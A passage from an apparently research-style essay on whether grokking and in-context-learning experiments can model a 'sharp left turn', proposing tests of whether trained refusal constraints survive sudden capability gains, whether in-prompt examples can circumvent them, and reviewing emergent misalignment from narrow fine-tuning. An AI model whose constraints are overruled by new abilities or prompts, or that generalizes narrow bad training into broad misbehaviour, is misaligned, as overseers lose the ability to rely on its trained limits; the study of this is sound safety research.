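- Held-out compliance: how often it refuses on the 1,028 covered pairs it never saw.
- Wrongful refusals: how often it refuses on held-out ordinary pairs.
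- Competent violations: how often it gives the true sum on held-out covered pairs.

"Refuse" is the right answer for about 10% of the training pairs, 13 times as many as any single number, so a network might learn to refuse whenever its confidence is low. It would then have perfect compliance without having learned the rule, and counting wrongful refusals would catch this. Counting competent violations distinguishes a network that adds where it should refuse, which resembles Soares's scenario, from one that outputs nonsense there, which does not.

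*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model when capabilities can appear suddenly. The experiment therefore also needs separate progress measures for addition and the constraint.

For addition, Nanda and colleagues tracked how strongly each key frequency contributed to the logits during training. They fitted the logit of each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of waves,

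logit of c ≈ Σ α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is the strength of frequency k. At the right answer every cosine is 1, so the sum of the strengths, A, is the logit that the rotation circuit gives to the true sum. The researcher should fit ordinary and covered pairs separately, because the network may behave differently on the 13 covered values of a. A Fourier transform of the whole table would smear that difference over many frequencies.

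For the constraint, a suitable measure is

r = logit of "refuse" − average logit of the 113 numbers

Each wave sums to zero over the 113 candidates, so a stronger rotation circuit leaves the average unchanged. r can therefore stay constant while A grows. Once the memorized answers are gone, the network refuses roughly when r is greater than A.

To compare timing, the researcher could use the method from *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024), which fits the same type of curve to training and validation accuracy to measure when each one jumps and how suddenly. If compliance changes in a single jump, fitting this type of curve to it would show whether it falls before, during or after the rise in task accuracy.

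### Erased or overruled

When a network stops refusing, addition may only be overruling a rule that the network still stores. The measures A and r separate this case from erasure. In this invented example, the rotation circuit gives the true sum a logit of 20 above the average:

| State of the rule | r on covered pairs | r on ordinary pairs | Answer on covered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 30 | −8 | Refuse |
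| Overruled | 12 | −8 | True sum |
| Erased | −8 | −8 | True sum |

An overruled network still treats covered pairs differently from ordinary ones. The researcher can confirm this by subtracting the fitted waves from the number logits. "Refuse" then has the highest logit on covered pairs, at 12 above the average, but not on ordinary pairs. If the network started to refuse on both, the edit would only have lowered its confidence in its sums.

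This edit works on the final output, so it would not reveal a refusal that the rotation circuit suppresses earlier in the network. The researcher should also delete neurons one at a time, as Doshi and colleagues did, starting with those most specialized to a single frequency, and then repeat the process in reverse order. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency explained at least 85% of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons. Deleting all 433 at once would leave little of the network, so deleting them gradually is more informative. Deleting equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of any change comes from general damage.

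Relearning can detect traces of the rule that deletion misses. The researcher trains a copy of the network with some refusals put back into the data and counts the steps until it follows the rule again. A network that still stores part of the rule should need fewer steps than one that never learned it.

A grokked network has small weights and therefore a high effective learning rate, as Lyle and colleagues define it, so it might learn refusals quickly even if it has retained nothing about them. It should therefore be compared with a grokked network of about the same weight norm that has trained only on sums, with the optimizer's running averages reset in both.

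A stricter version puts back only the refusals for *a* from 100 to 105, along with the ordinary pairs, and tests *a* from 106 to 112. Nothing in these data indicates that the rule extends beyond 105, so if refusals also return for the higher numbers, and more than in the comparison network, the old rule was probably still there. If they don't, and the other tests also find nothing, "erased" is the best description, although a trace too weak for any of these tests to detect could remain.

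### Reading the outcomes

In this table, "fall" means that held-out compliance drops while task accuracy is high or rising, unless otherwise noted. Random-answer networks are the exception because they never learn to add.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Compliance falls at the jump after late removal, and more slowly after grokking and with random answers | The jump speeds up the loss |
| Compliance falls equally fast in every arm that loses its refusals | Weight decay or ordinary forgetting is enough |
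| Compliance falls at the jump in the kept arm, but survives in the kept versions with random answers and after grokking | The transition displaces a rule that the data still support |
| Compliance falls as the network learns to add, with or without a delay, but not with random answers | The general solution matters, and the long memorization phase does not |
| Held-out compliance falls but trained compliance stays high | Stored exceptions have replaced the rule |
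| Compliance stays high, but so do wrongful refusals | The network refuses too broadly to count as compliant |
| Compliance and task accuracy both fall | Training has damaged the network more generally |
| Compliance stays high in every arm, with few wrongful refusals | The constraint survives the transition in this setting |

The third row comes closest to claim 2, that alignment techniques which worked before will fail during the transition. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports a late collapse in test accuracy while training accuracy stays perfect, and such a collapse could also make both scores fall. Every arm should therefore have the same observation window, counted in epochs after the refusals are removed. In the versions that keep the refusals, the window should start at the matching epoch.

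Each row also has two variants, because the network may lose the rule or keep it but override it. If the jump raises A and leaves r unchanged, compliance can collapse at the transition even though the network still has the full constraint.

### How many networks

Each trained network counts as one trial, because the 1,028 held-out covered pairs all test the same set of weights. The researcher should use the same seeds in every arm and define failure beforehand, for instance as held-out compliance below 50% at the end of the window with task accuracy above 95%. A few spare seeds are also necessary because some networks may not grok. In one set of runs in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), 28 of 30 did.

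Suppose 20 networks grok in the kept arm and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

After twenty successes in a row, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the constraint's failure rate is still about one network in seven.

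## Held-out examples in one task and new domains

A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 can correctly add pairs of numbers held out from its training data, but this is still the task it was trained on. Claim 1, that an AI's capabilities will generalize far, is about domains the AI wasn't trained on.

### Another modulus, another operation, longer numbers

A person who understands addition modulo 113 can also add modulo 97, subtract modulo 113 and add longer numbers. Nanda and colleagues' network can do none of these, mostly because its input format has no way to represent these problems.

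The network's input is "a b =", which leaves no place to state a modulus. *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) points out that networks in this line of work output a single token, so the number of possible tokens equals the modulus. A researcher could still compare the network's usual answers with the sums modulo 97. On the 9,409 pairs of numbers below 97, it would get 4,753 right, or 50.5%. These are the pairs with a sum below 97, which don't wrap around under either modulus. It would get all the others wrong, so the score would reflect the overlap between the two addition tables, not any transfer of skill.

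The input has no symbol for the operation either. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) added such a symbol and trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. To test whether learning one operation helps with another, they copied part of a grokked network into a new network, froze that part and trained the rest on the new operation. They ran each combination three times.

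An embedding trained on addition sped up grokking on subtraction, and vice versa. Transferring an embedding between multiplication and either of these operations hindered grokking. When the team froze the middle of the network instead of the embedding, transfer between addition and multiplication helped in both directions, but the middle of a network trained on subtraction made even subtraction hard to learn.

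Addition and multiplication could share the middle part of a network because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. With a new embedding, a network could place each number at the angle for its exponent and reuse the machinery that adds angles. Beyond such cases, transfer from elementary arithmetic worked for linear expressions such as 2a − b, but rarely for higher-degree ones. Even where transfer worked, the network still had to train on the new operation.

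The network can't process longer numbers because it represents each number as one symbol and has no symbol for 114. Researchers who study longer inputs therefore write numbers as digits. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that some transformers trained on addition modulo 100 or 1,000 could handle longer numbers than those in training. For moduli 101 and 128, no model learned even the five-digit sums in its training range.

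*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the success at modulus 100. Only the last two digits matter, so 11,234 + 15,678 has the same answer as 34 + 78, and a network can handle longer numbers by ignoring the extra digits. For most other moduli, including 113, every digit affects the answer because the modulus doesn't divide any power of 10. Their theory predicts that a network trained to convergence on n-digit numbers with such a modulus will fail on longer ones. If a network trained on four-digit numbers with modulus 113 ignored the fifth digit, it would answer 19 for 11,234 + 15,678 instead of 18.

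The earlier failure at 101 doesn't test this prediction, because those models had no skill to extend. Xu and colleagues report that their experiments on GPT-style models agree with the theory.

### Composition and comparison

A less demanding test is whether a network can apply a grokked rule to facts it has learned only individually. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, similar to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many two-step combinations, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They left 5% of the facts out of every training combination.

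The network grokked new combinations of the other facts. It fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on these new combinations never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. The network made no progress on combinations of the reserved facts in 2 million steps.

The team also trained a network to compare two entities, for instance to decide which is younger. This network grokked too, and it could compare entities correctly even when the relevant facts were reserved ones.

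To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In the composition task, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers look up her year of birth. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of every fact used as a second step, and nothing in training leads the network to store the reserved facts there. In the comparison task, the network looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, where it stores all the facts.

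The team uses Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory to explain why the network groks. With 7.2 training combinations per fact, a memorizing circuit has to store about eight items for each fact, while the general circuit stores at most two copies of it. I think the theory also explains where generalization stops. An extra copy of a reserved fact in the upper layers would add to the parameter norm without lowering the training loss, so the same weight decay that favors the general circuit also discourages the extra copy.

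Sharing weights between a transformer's lower and upper layers removes the need for separate copies of each fact, and it improved composition on reserved facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network until it could combine reserved facts, then taught it 2,000 new ones. The network could often complete the second step immediately when a new fact came first in a combination, but when the new fact came second, it found the right intermediate entity without reaching the final answer.

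He and colleagues also produced what they call "fake" grokking by adding training combinations in which the reserved facts came second. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the network did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity and failed to combine new facts with old ones. A delayed jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the intended rule.

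### A missing entry in a rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, withheld part of the rule itself. The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that are all updated at every time step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and otherwise 0. Gray picked one of the eight patterns that three cells can form, such as 111, and excluded the network's predictions from the loss wherever that pattern occurred.

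Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer here. The correct output for 111 is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell all give 0, the three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. If patterns at distances 1, 2 and 3 have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total evidence for the correct answer is

−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

This can't be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard interpolation methods, and every method tested scored 0% on the missing pattern.

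A two-layer transformer could do better because it predicted four time steps in a row, using each prediction to make the next. A wrong value for 111 caused errors in later cells, which did count toward the loss. In runs of 50 epochs, 8 of 80 networks recovered the missing output. Gray then trained for 220 epochs on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 networks succeeded. Accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the others passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Gray calls this "grokking-like", but the rise started before the network had fully fitted its training examples.

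Gray repeated the test with chains of two operations on whole numbers. The networks trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. In four cases that Gray analysed closely, average accuracy on the missing pair was between 28% and 73%, while the comparison methods reached at most 18%.

These results are good evidence against the claim that transformers can only interpolate between training examples, but much weaker evidence for claim 1, because the training data still contained information about the missing output. Gray shows that two time steps are enough to determine that output. Wang and colleagues found something similar in a harder comparison task. Their network never received certain attribute values, only the results of comparisons involving them, and it reached 99.3% accuracy on new comparisons that followed from the training data. In a domain with no training data, wrong answers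 would not raise the loss even indirectly.

### Several tasks in one network

Testing Claim 1a, that capabilities in all domains will generalize at the same time, requires more than one task. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained each transformer on three operations modulo 97: a + b, a × b and a² + b². The tasks shared all layers except the final readout. Xu trained three networks at each strength of weight decay and recorded when test accuracy on each task first reached 90%.

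| Weight decay | Steps until the last task grokked | Steps between the first and last task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,900–30,500 | 1,600–12,600 |
| 0.5 | 25,000–27,000 | 700–2,200 |
| 0.3 | 47,800–62,400 | 0–1,700 |
| 0.2 | 69,400–90,000 | 300–7,000 |
| 0.1 | 149,300–232,400 | 3,400–7,100 |

In 12 of the 15 runs, the gap was less than 10% of the time the last task took. The exceptions were the three runs at a weight decay of 1.0, where the largest gap was 41%. Networks without weight decay did not generalize on any task.

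Xu describes a consistent order, with multiplication first and addition last. The runs at a weight decay of 1.0 follow this order, but most of those at 0.3 and below do not. In runs with only addition and multiplication at a weight decay of 0.1, addition came first on average. There may be no fixed order when the transitions are so close together.

The tasks' similar training settings could explain the small gaps even if claim 1a is false. Each task had its own training examples, the same share of its table in training, and the same weight decay on the shared layers, so three separate networks with these settings might also grok at about the same time. A better test would give one task less data, so that it would normally grok much later. If it still grokked along with the others, learning one task would have helped with another.

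Sharing a network doesn't always help. Furuta and colleagues found that some mixtures of operations grokked together and sooner, while in others the operations interfered with each other and the network failed to find a good solution. Whether capabilities arrive together seems to depend on how much of the computation they can share. This fits Vika and colleagues' suggestion that many skills might depend on one missing piece, but it is no reason to expect that all skills do.

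### Language models that train on most text once

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. It is trained on most of that text only about once, so it doesn't spend thousands of epochs on examples it has already fitted. Anyone looking for grokking in pretraining therefore has to redefine both memorization and delay.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models' grammar on sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so chance is 50%.

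From each sentence, the team extracted a short phrase that contained the contrast, in this case "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase occurs word for word in the text used for those 2,000 steps. Exposed pairs play the role of the training set, and the rest play the role of the test set. The delay is

lag = (first step with 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs) − (first step with 80% accuracy on exposed pairs)

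In the 60-million-parameter models, the lag was between 100 and 900 steps for five kinds of grammar. To check whether group size alone produced the lag, Muckatira and colleagues regrouped the pairs at random 1,000 times. For each kind of grammar, the actual lag was significantly longer than the lags from the random groupings in at least two training runs.

These five are a selected sample. The benchmark has 67 sets of sentence pairs, but the models learned 19 too early to measure and never learned 27 well enough. Further filters left six, and the team excluded one from the main analysis because it showed no lag. The study shows that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

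It is also unclear how much memorization contributes to the lag. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model could learn to apply a grammatical rule to common words first without memorizing any phrases. Random regrouping doesn't rule this out. Some exposed phrases may also have first appeared in the text after the model was already getting the pair right. And as the team acknowledges, the training text may have contained other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule, so success on unexposed pairs is closer to applying that rule to new combinations of words than to generalizing to a new domain.

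Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. They count a text as memorized from step t* if the following holds at every saved version from t* onwards:

loss(t) ≤ ε and |loss(t) − final loss| ≤ δ

Here ε and δ are small thresholds, so the loss must be low and stay near its final value. Generalization is accuracy on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and science, which the team measured after briefly fine-tuning each version to follow instructions. Generalization is delayed if accuracy rises well after the loss levels off.

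Li and colleagues grouped texts by when the model memorized them and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. In the four matched groups they show for mathematics, accuracy rose after the loss had levelled off, with longer delays for texts memorized later. The groups improved at different times, so the whole model did not grok at a single point. The team calls this "local grokking".

A text can count as "memorized" here before the model has trained on it, if the model already predicts it well. The team acknowledges that earlier studies might have called this generalization. The grouping also makes the jumps look sharper. Each group contains the questions that the model answers correctly from a certain saved version onwards, so the group's accuracy has to jump at that version. The shape of these curves is therefore poor evidence for claim 1b, that capabilities arrive in a discrete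 transition. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden progress. Each layer of OLMoE contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. After the training loss levelled off, similar texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts. This similarity tracked benchmark accuracy much more closely than the loss did. With at most ten saved versions of the model, however, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

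### Which claims grokking can represent

Grokking fits claim 1b best, since a small network switches from stored answers to a general circuit. In language models, the evidence so far points to many separate changes, each in one kind of grammar or one group of texts. Each of these changes could be abrupt without the model as a whole changing suddenly.

Grokking experiments can only partly test Claim 1a. Training a network on several tasks can show whether capabilities arrive together, but so far only for tasks that each have their own training examples.

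Modular addition can't represent claim 1. The comparison task comes closer, because the network applies a grokked rule to facts it has never used in a comparison. A researcher could also use this task to improve the proposed experiment. The constraint could be to refuse whenever either entity has the highest of the 20 possible values, which would cover about 10% of comparisons. The researcher would train the refusals only on ordinary facts, wait for the network to grok, and then test it on reserved facts.

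If the network compared reserved facts correctly but did not refuse when it should, its capability would have generalized further than its constraint. The parallel circuit suggests that this need not happen, because a refusal rule that uses the retrieved values should also work for reserved facts, though a rule stored by entity name would not. This experiment would still cover only one task, whereas a language model can take on a new task from examples in its prompt.

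## Induction heads and in-context learning as other test beds

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given a few translated words, a model can often translate the next one. Part of this ability appears abruptly during training, and it applies to tasks that the developers never chose. A researcher could therefore train in a constraint before the ability forms and check afterwards whether the constraint still holds, as in the grokking experiment.

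### How an induction head works

Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. One of their examples is the opening of a Harry Potter book. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred and the model has just read "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the pair works like this:

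1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each word to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the new "Mrs" against this information and attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its logit as the next word.

This works for any pair of words, whether or not the pair occurred in training, but it can also produce wrong predictions. Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

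Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Since the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (as a geometric average) at the 500th position as at the 50th. Before the jump, the ratio was below about 1.16.

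Induction heads formed in the same period, which was perhaps 1–2% of the whole training run for large models. The jump was not especially sudden relative to the training before it. It took up half of the training completed by the time it ended, whereas the climb in Nanda and colleagues' addition network took up at most a third.

The team also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models can't form the pair and never developed much in-context learning. The researchers then changed the keys, the vectors that attention heads match against, so that each position's key could include the previous position's:

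new key at position j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Here, s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer do what otherwise takes two, and one-layer models with this change developed in-context learning. In larger models, the jump came earlier.

Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. This is strong evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in those models, but the researchers had no deletion results for their largest models. The jump in in-context learning in the largest models might instead occur when a model learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

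### Three parts that depend on each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the change is sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on handwritten characters from Omniglot, a standard image collection. Each prompt showed two labelled characters, then an unlabelled example of one of them. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to find the answer in the current one. It soon learned to choose one of the two labels shown, but its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while before rising quickly to 99.99%.

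The team repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed at their fully trained behaviour from the start, a method they call clamping. They identified three parts: the previous-token head, the matching and the copying. With the previous-token head fixed, the jump took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When the model had only the copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau.

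A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how smooth learning can produce a jump. Let a, b and c stand for the strengths of the three parts, each with a target of 1:

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training changes a, the strength of one part of the circuit, at a rate of bc(1 − abc), where b and c are the strengths of the other two parts. When all three are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. When a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part is of little use until the others exist, so all three grow slowly at first and then speed up together. As in grokking, the parts can develop while the curve is flat, but studying this by clamping requires knowledge of the finished circuit.

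Researchers can also shift the timing of the jump. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching and using more labels slowed the copying, and both changes delayed the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time.

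Induction heads are also redundant. In the 2024 experiments, the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, but deleting it lowered the full network's accuracy by only about 1%. If a constraint is also stored redundantly, deleting one head at a time could miss it.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning doesn't always last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on 20 images each of 1,600 kinds of Omniglot character. Every prompt contained eight labelled images, three of them of the same kind as the query. Each kind always had the same label, so the network could label the query either by matching it to images in the prompt or by using the label stored in its weights.

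To see which method the network used, the team tested it on prompts with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, where stored labels are useless. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then fell, while the training loss kept going down. The new runs lasted up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect. Using more kinds of character made the decline more gradual. The ability also faded when the team replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models, but they did not check whether it fades in full language models.

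Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Weight decay helped here too, and with enough of it, in-context learning did not fade in the time tested. This suggests that matching requires a smaller weight norm than storing the labels, which fits the circuit efficiency theory. But with too much weight decay, the fading returned.

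The team attributes the fading to imperfect matching, since attention always spreads a little weight over the wrong positions. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding more confident answers, which stored labels can eventually provide.

Fading in-context learning may be a better model of the lost alignment in a sharp left turn than of the gained capability. The training data allowed the network to use the prompt but never required it. Using the prompt and recalling answers stored in the weights gave the same results in training, so the training loss could not reveal the switch from one to the other. An alignment property that makes no difference to the training answers could disappear in the same way.

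### Competition and cooperation

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 kinds of character, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They swapped the two labels in a prompt so that the prompt and the network's stored associations led to different answers. The network first followed the prompt and later followed its stored associations. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

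The network's final method was a hybrid that used stored associations to choose among the labels in the prompt. The network performed barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt.

The two methods also shared parts. The second layer, which copies a label to the output, hardly changed during the switch, while the first-layer heads shifted their attention from the previous token to their own position. When the team combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, the network behaved much as it had at those points, except at the very start of training.

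Sharing a layer with the method that later replaced it helped in-context learning to form. When trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the finished run. This suggests that whether a constraint survives the switch may depend on where it is stored, since a rule in the shared layer has a better chance of lasting.

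*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds a similar competition in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Learning was concentrated in four directions in the weights, three for using the context and one for stored associations. For rare items, only using the context worked.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the fading without competing circuits. In their task, a model has to infer a linear rule from noisy examples in the prompt. The best strategy for the training data is to average the training rules, giving each one the weight

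weight = exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the prompt) / (2ε²))

where ε is the noise level. This strategy treats every new rule as a mixture of old ones, so it fails on rules unlike those in training. The general strategy fits a rule to the prompt's examples directly.

Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, a method whose features are fixed in advance, so it can't form circuits. As the training data grew, it first learned the average training rule, then approximated the general strategy, and finally memorized the training rules. The general strategy is roughly the memorizing strategy without its finer detail. They also found that removing finer statistical detail from the training rules substantially delayed memorization in transformers, even though the number of rules stayed the same.

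The theory shows that fading doesn't require circuits, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that circuits competed in Singh and colleagues' 2025 networks. It also describes the effect of more data, which is not quite the same as longer training.

Both accounts give the training data a large role. When the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related effect in fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. The models' use of context declined quickly when the examples were chosen at random, and the models were more prone to copy labels from the prompt when the examples were similar to the query.

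### Arithmetic tasks found only in the prompt

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, combined in-context learning with modular arithmetic. Each task has the form

z = ax + by modulo 29

with hidden values of a and b, which gives 841 tasks. The network sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z and has to work out the next z.

Suppose a and b are both 6. If the prompt contains (1, 2) → 18, the network can solve (2, 4) by doubling the answer to get 36, which leaves 7 when divided by 29. The team calls this ratio matching. To solve (3, 2), the network needs a second example, such as (1, 0) → 6. Adding the answer for (1, 2) to twice the answer for (1, 0) gives 30, which leaves 1. Four-layer networks used ratio matching when the prompt had few examples and switched to the more powerful method of combining examples when it had many, without any change to their weights.

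Six-layer networks could solve tasks absent from training only if they had trained on at least 256 tasks. With exactly 256, this ability rose and then faded despite weight decay. Perhaps 256 tasks are few enough for a network of this size to memorize easily. Two- and four-layer networks did not show this fading.

In the same kind of task, Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, looked for a sign of generalization that doesn't require correct answers. They sampled several plausible versions of a network's weights and computed

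epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The difference is large when each version is confident but the versions disagree. This difference fell sharply when the networks generalized.

Developers could use such a signal in new domains where they don't know the right answers. But the uncertainty would also be low if all the versions agreed on a wrong rule, so low uncertainty can't show that a constraint has generalized correctly. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing networks trained on different numbers of tasks, so it supports weaker conclusions about timing within one run.

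### The mechanisms proposed for the turn

Vika and colleagues list several ways an AI's capabilities might generalize far. Training might produce a general meta-learning algorithm that replaces many narrow heuristics and learns much faster. The AI might improve by searching or reasoning internally, or by writing notes to itself, much as human culture outpaced genetic evolution. It might also gain memory or time to think, and alignment methods that had worked on a more limited system might then stop working.

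One proposal is that a rapid transition could work like prompting, where training has already given the AI the relevant abilities and the right input brings them out. No weights change at that moment, so alignment methods that adjust weights can't act during the transition.

In-context learning resembles both the meta-learning and the prompting mechanism more closely than grokking does, because it is a learned way of learning and a prompt determines what the model does with it. Olsson and colleagues point out that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate. But an induction head only continues patterns, so it is far from a general reasoner that outpaces its own training.

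| | Grokking on modular addition | Induction heads in language models | Transient in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | Climb takes up to a third of training so far | Jump takes half of training so far | Gradual fading |
| Breadth | Unseen pairs in one task | Repeated patterns in any text | New labels for images in the prompt |
| Repeated data | Thousands of passes over the same pairs | Not needed | Needed, so that the network can store the labels |
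| Realism | Low | High | Low to moderate |
| Adding a constraint | Easy, since all inputs are known | Hard, since ordinary text is so varied | Fairly easy, since the researcher builds the prompts |

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows the need for repetition. Its initial design used a new classification rule for every prompt, which made about 410 million rules, too many for the weights to store. Training can also take much longer when the model can solve the task either from its weights or in context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses 40 million steps for data with fixed labels, but 1 million for data that only in-context learning can solve.

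Language models also pose a problem for testing claim 2, that alignment methods fail during the transition. Their induction heads form early in pretraining, but developers usually do most alignment training after pretraining. An experiment would have to do the alignment training before the induction heads form.

### Training a rule before the ability forms

He and colleagues' arithmetic tasks offer a practical way to do this. Their two-layer networks form a circuit related to the induction-head pair, in which one head gathers the numbers within an example and a later head copies information from earlier examples. The following design is a proposal and would need a pilot.

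The researcher trains a four-layer network on 512 of the 841 tasks and keeps the other 329 for testing. The network gets an extra output, "refuse", which it must give whenever x in the final question is 26, 27 or 28. This rule applies to 87 of the 841 possible questions in each task.

1. Include refusals in 256 of the training tasks. In the other 256, leave out the covered questions altogether.
2. Never put a covered question among the prompt's examples, so that the network can learn the rule only through its weights.
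3. Before accuracy on unseen tasks rises, and before the copying heads form, check that the network refuses on held-out covered questions.
4. Continue training until the network can solve unseen tasks. Run one branch with the refusals still in the data and another without them.
5. Measure refusals on the 329 unseen tasks and on both groups of training tasks.

The result would resemble claim 2 if the network followed the rule on unseen tasks before the transition but solved them without refusing afterwards. If from the start it had refused only on the 256 tasks with refusals, the capability would simply have generalized further than the constraint.

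The controls from the grokking protocol carry over with small changes. For a comparison run without a transition, the researcher can train on only 64 tasks, half of them with refusals, because a network trained on so few tasks should never learn to solve unseen ones.

This is an input rule, so it could persist without in-context learning. A result rule, which requires a refusal whenever the answer is 26, 27 or 28, would be a harder test because the network would first have to work out an unseen task from the prompt. The result rule covers 87 questions in every task except the one where a and b are both 0.

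A second test uses a prompt with examples that contradict the rule. The researcher includes one, two, four or eight questions the rule covers, each with its true answer, then asks another covered question. If a few examples stop the refusals after the transition but not before, the new ability has created a way around the constraint. This resembles the prompting mechanism, since the weights stay fixed. However, refusals before the transition would be weak evidence that the rule is robust, because the examples wouldn't affect a network that can't yet use its prompt.

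The researcher could also check the constraint in a six-layer network trained on 256 tasks. The network's ability to solve unseen tasks rises and later fades, so the same run has two transitions to check.

### Emergent misalignment

Alignment can also change broadly without a jump in capability. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven. The models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned their answers would be afterwards.

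The evidence for a sudden onset is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did cause misalignment, but no reproducible shift in the models' representations consistently predicted when it would begin. A few aligned examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

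These experiments use language models that have had alignment training, which the arithmetic networks lack. But the fine-tuning data directly reward bad behaviour, whereas claim 2 is about alignment failing as capability grows. A closer test would fine-tune a model on a harmless skill that improves suddenly, then check whether its alignment on unrelated questions changes at the same time.

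## What the results could show about the sharp left turn

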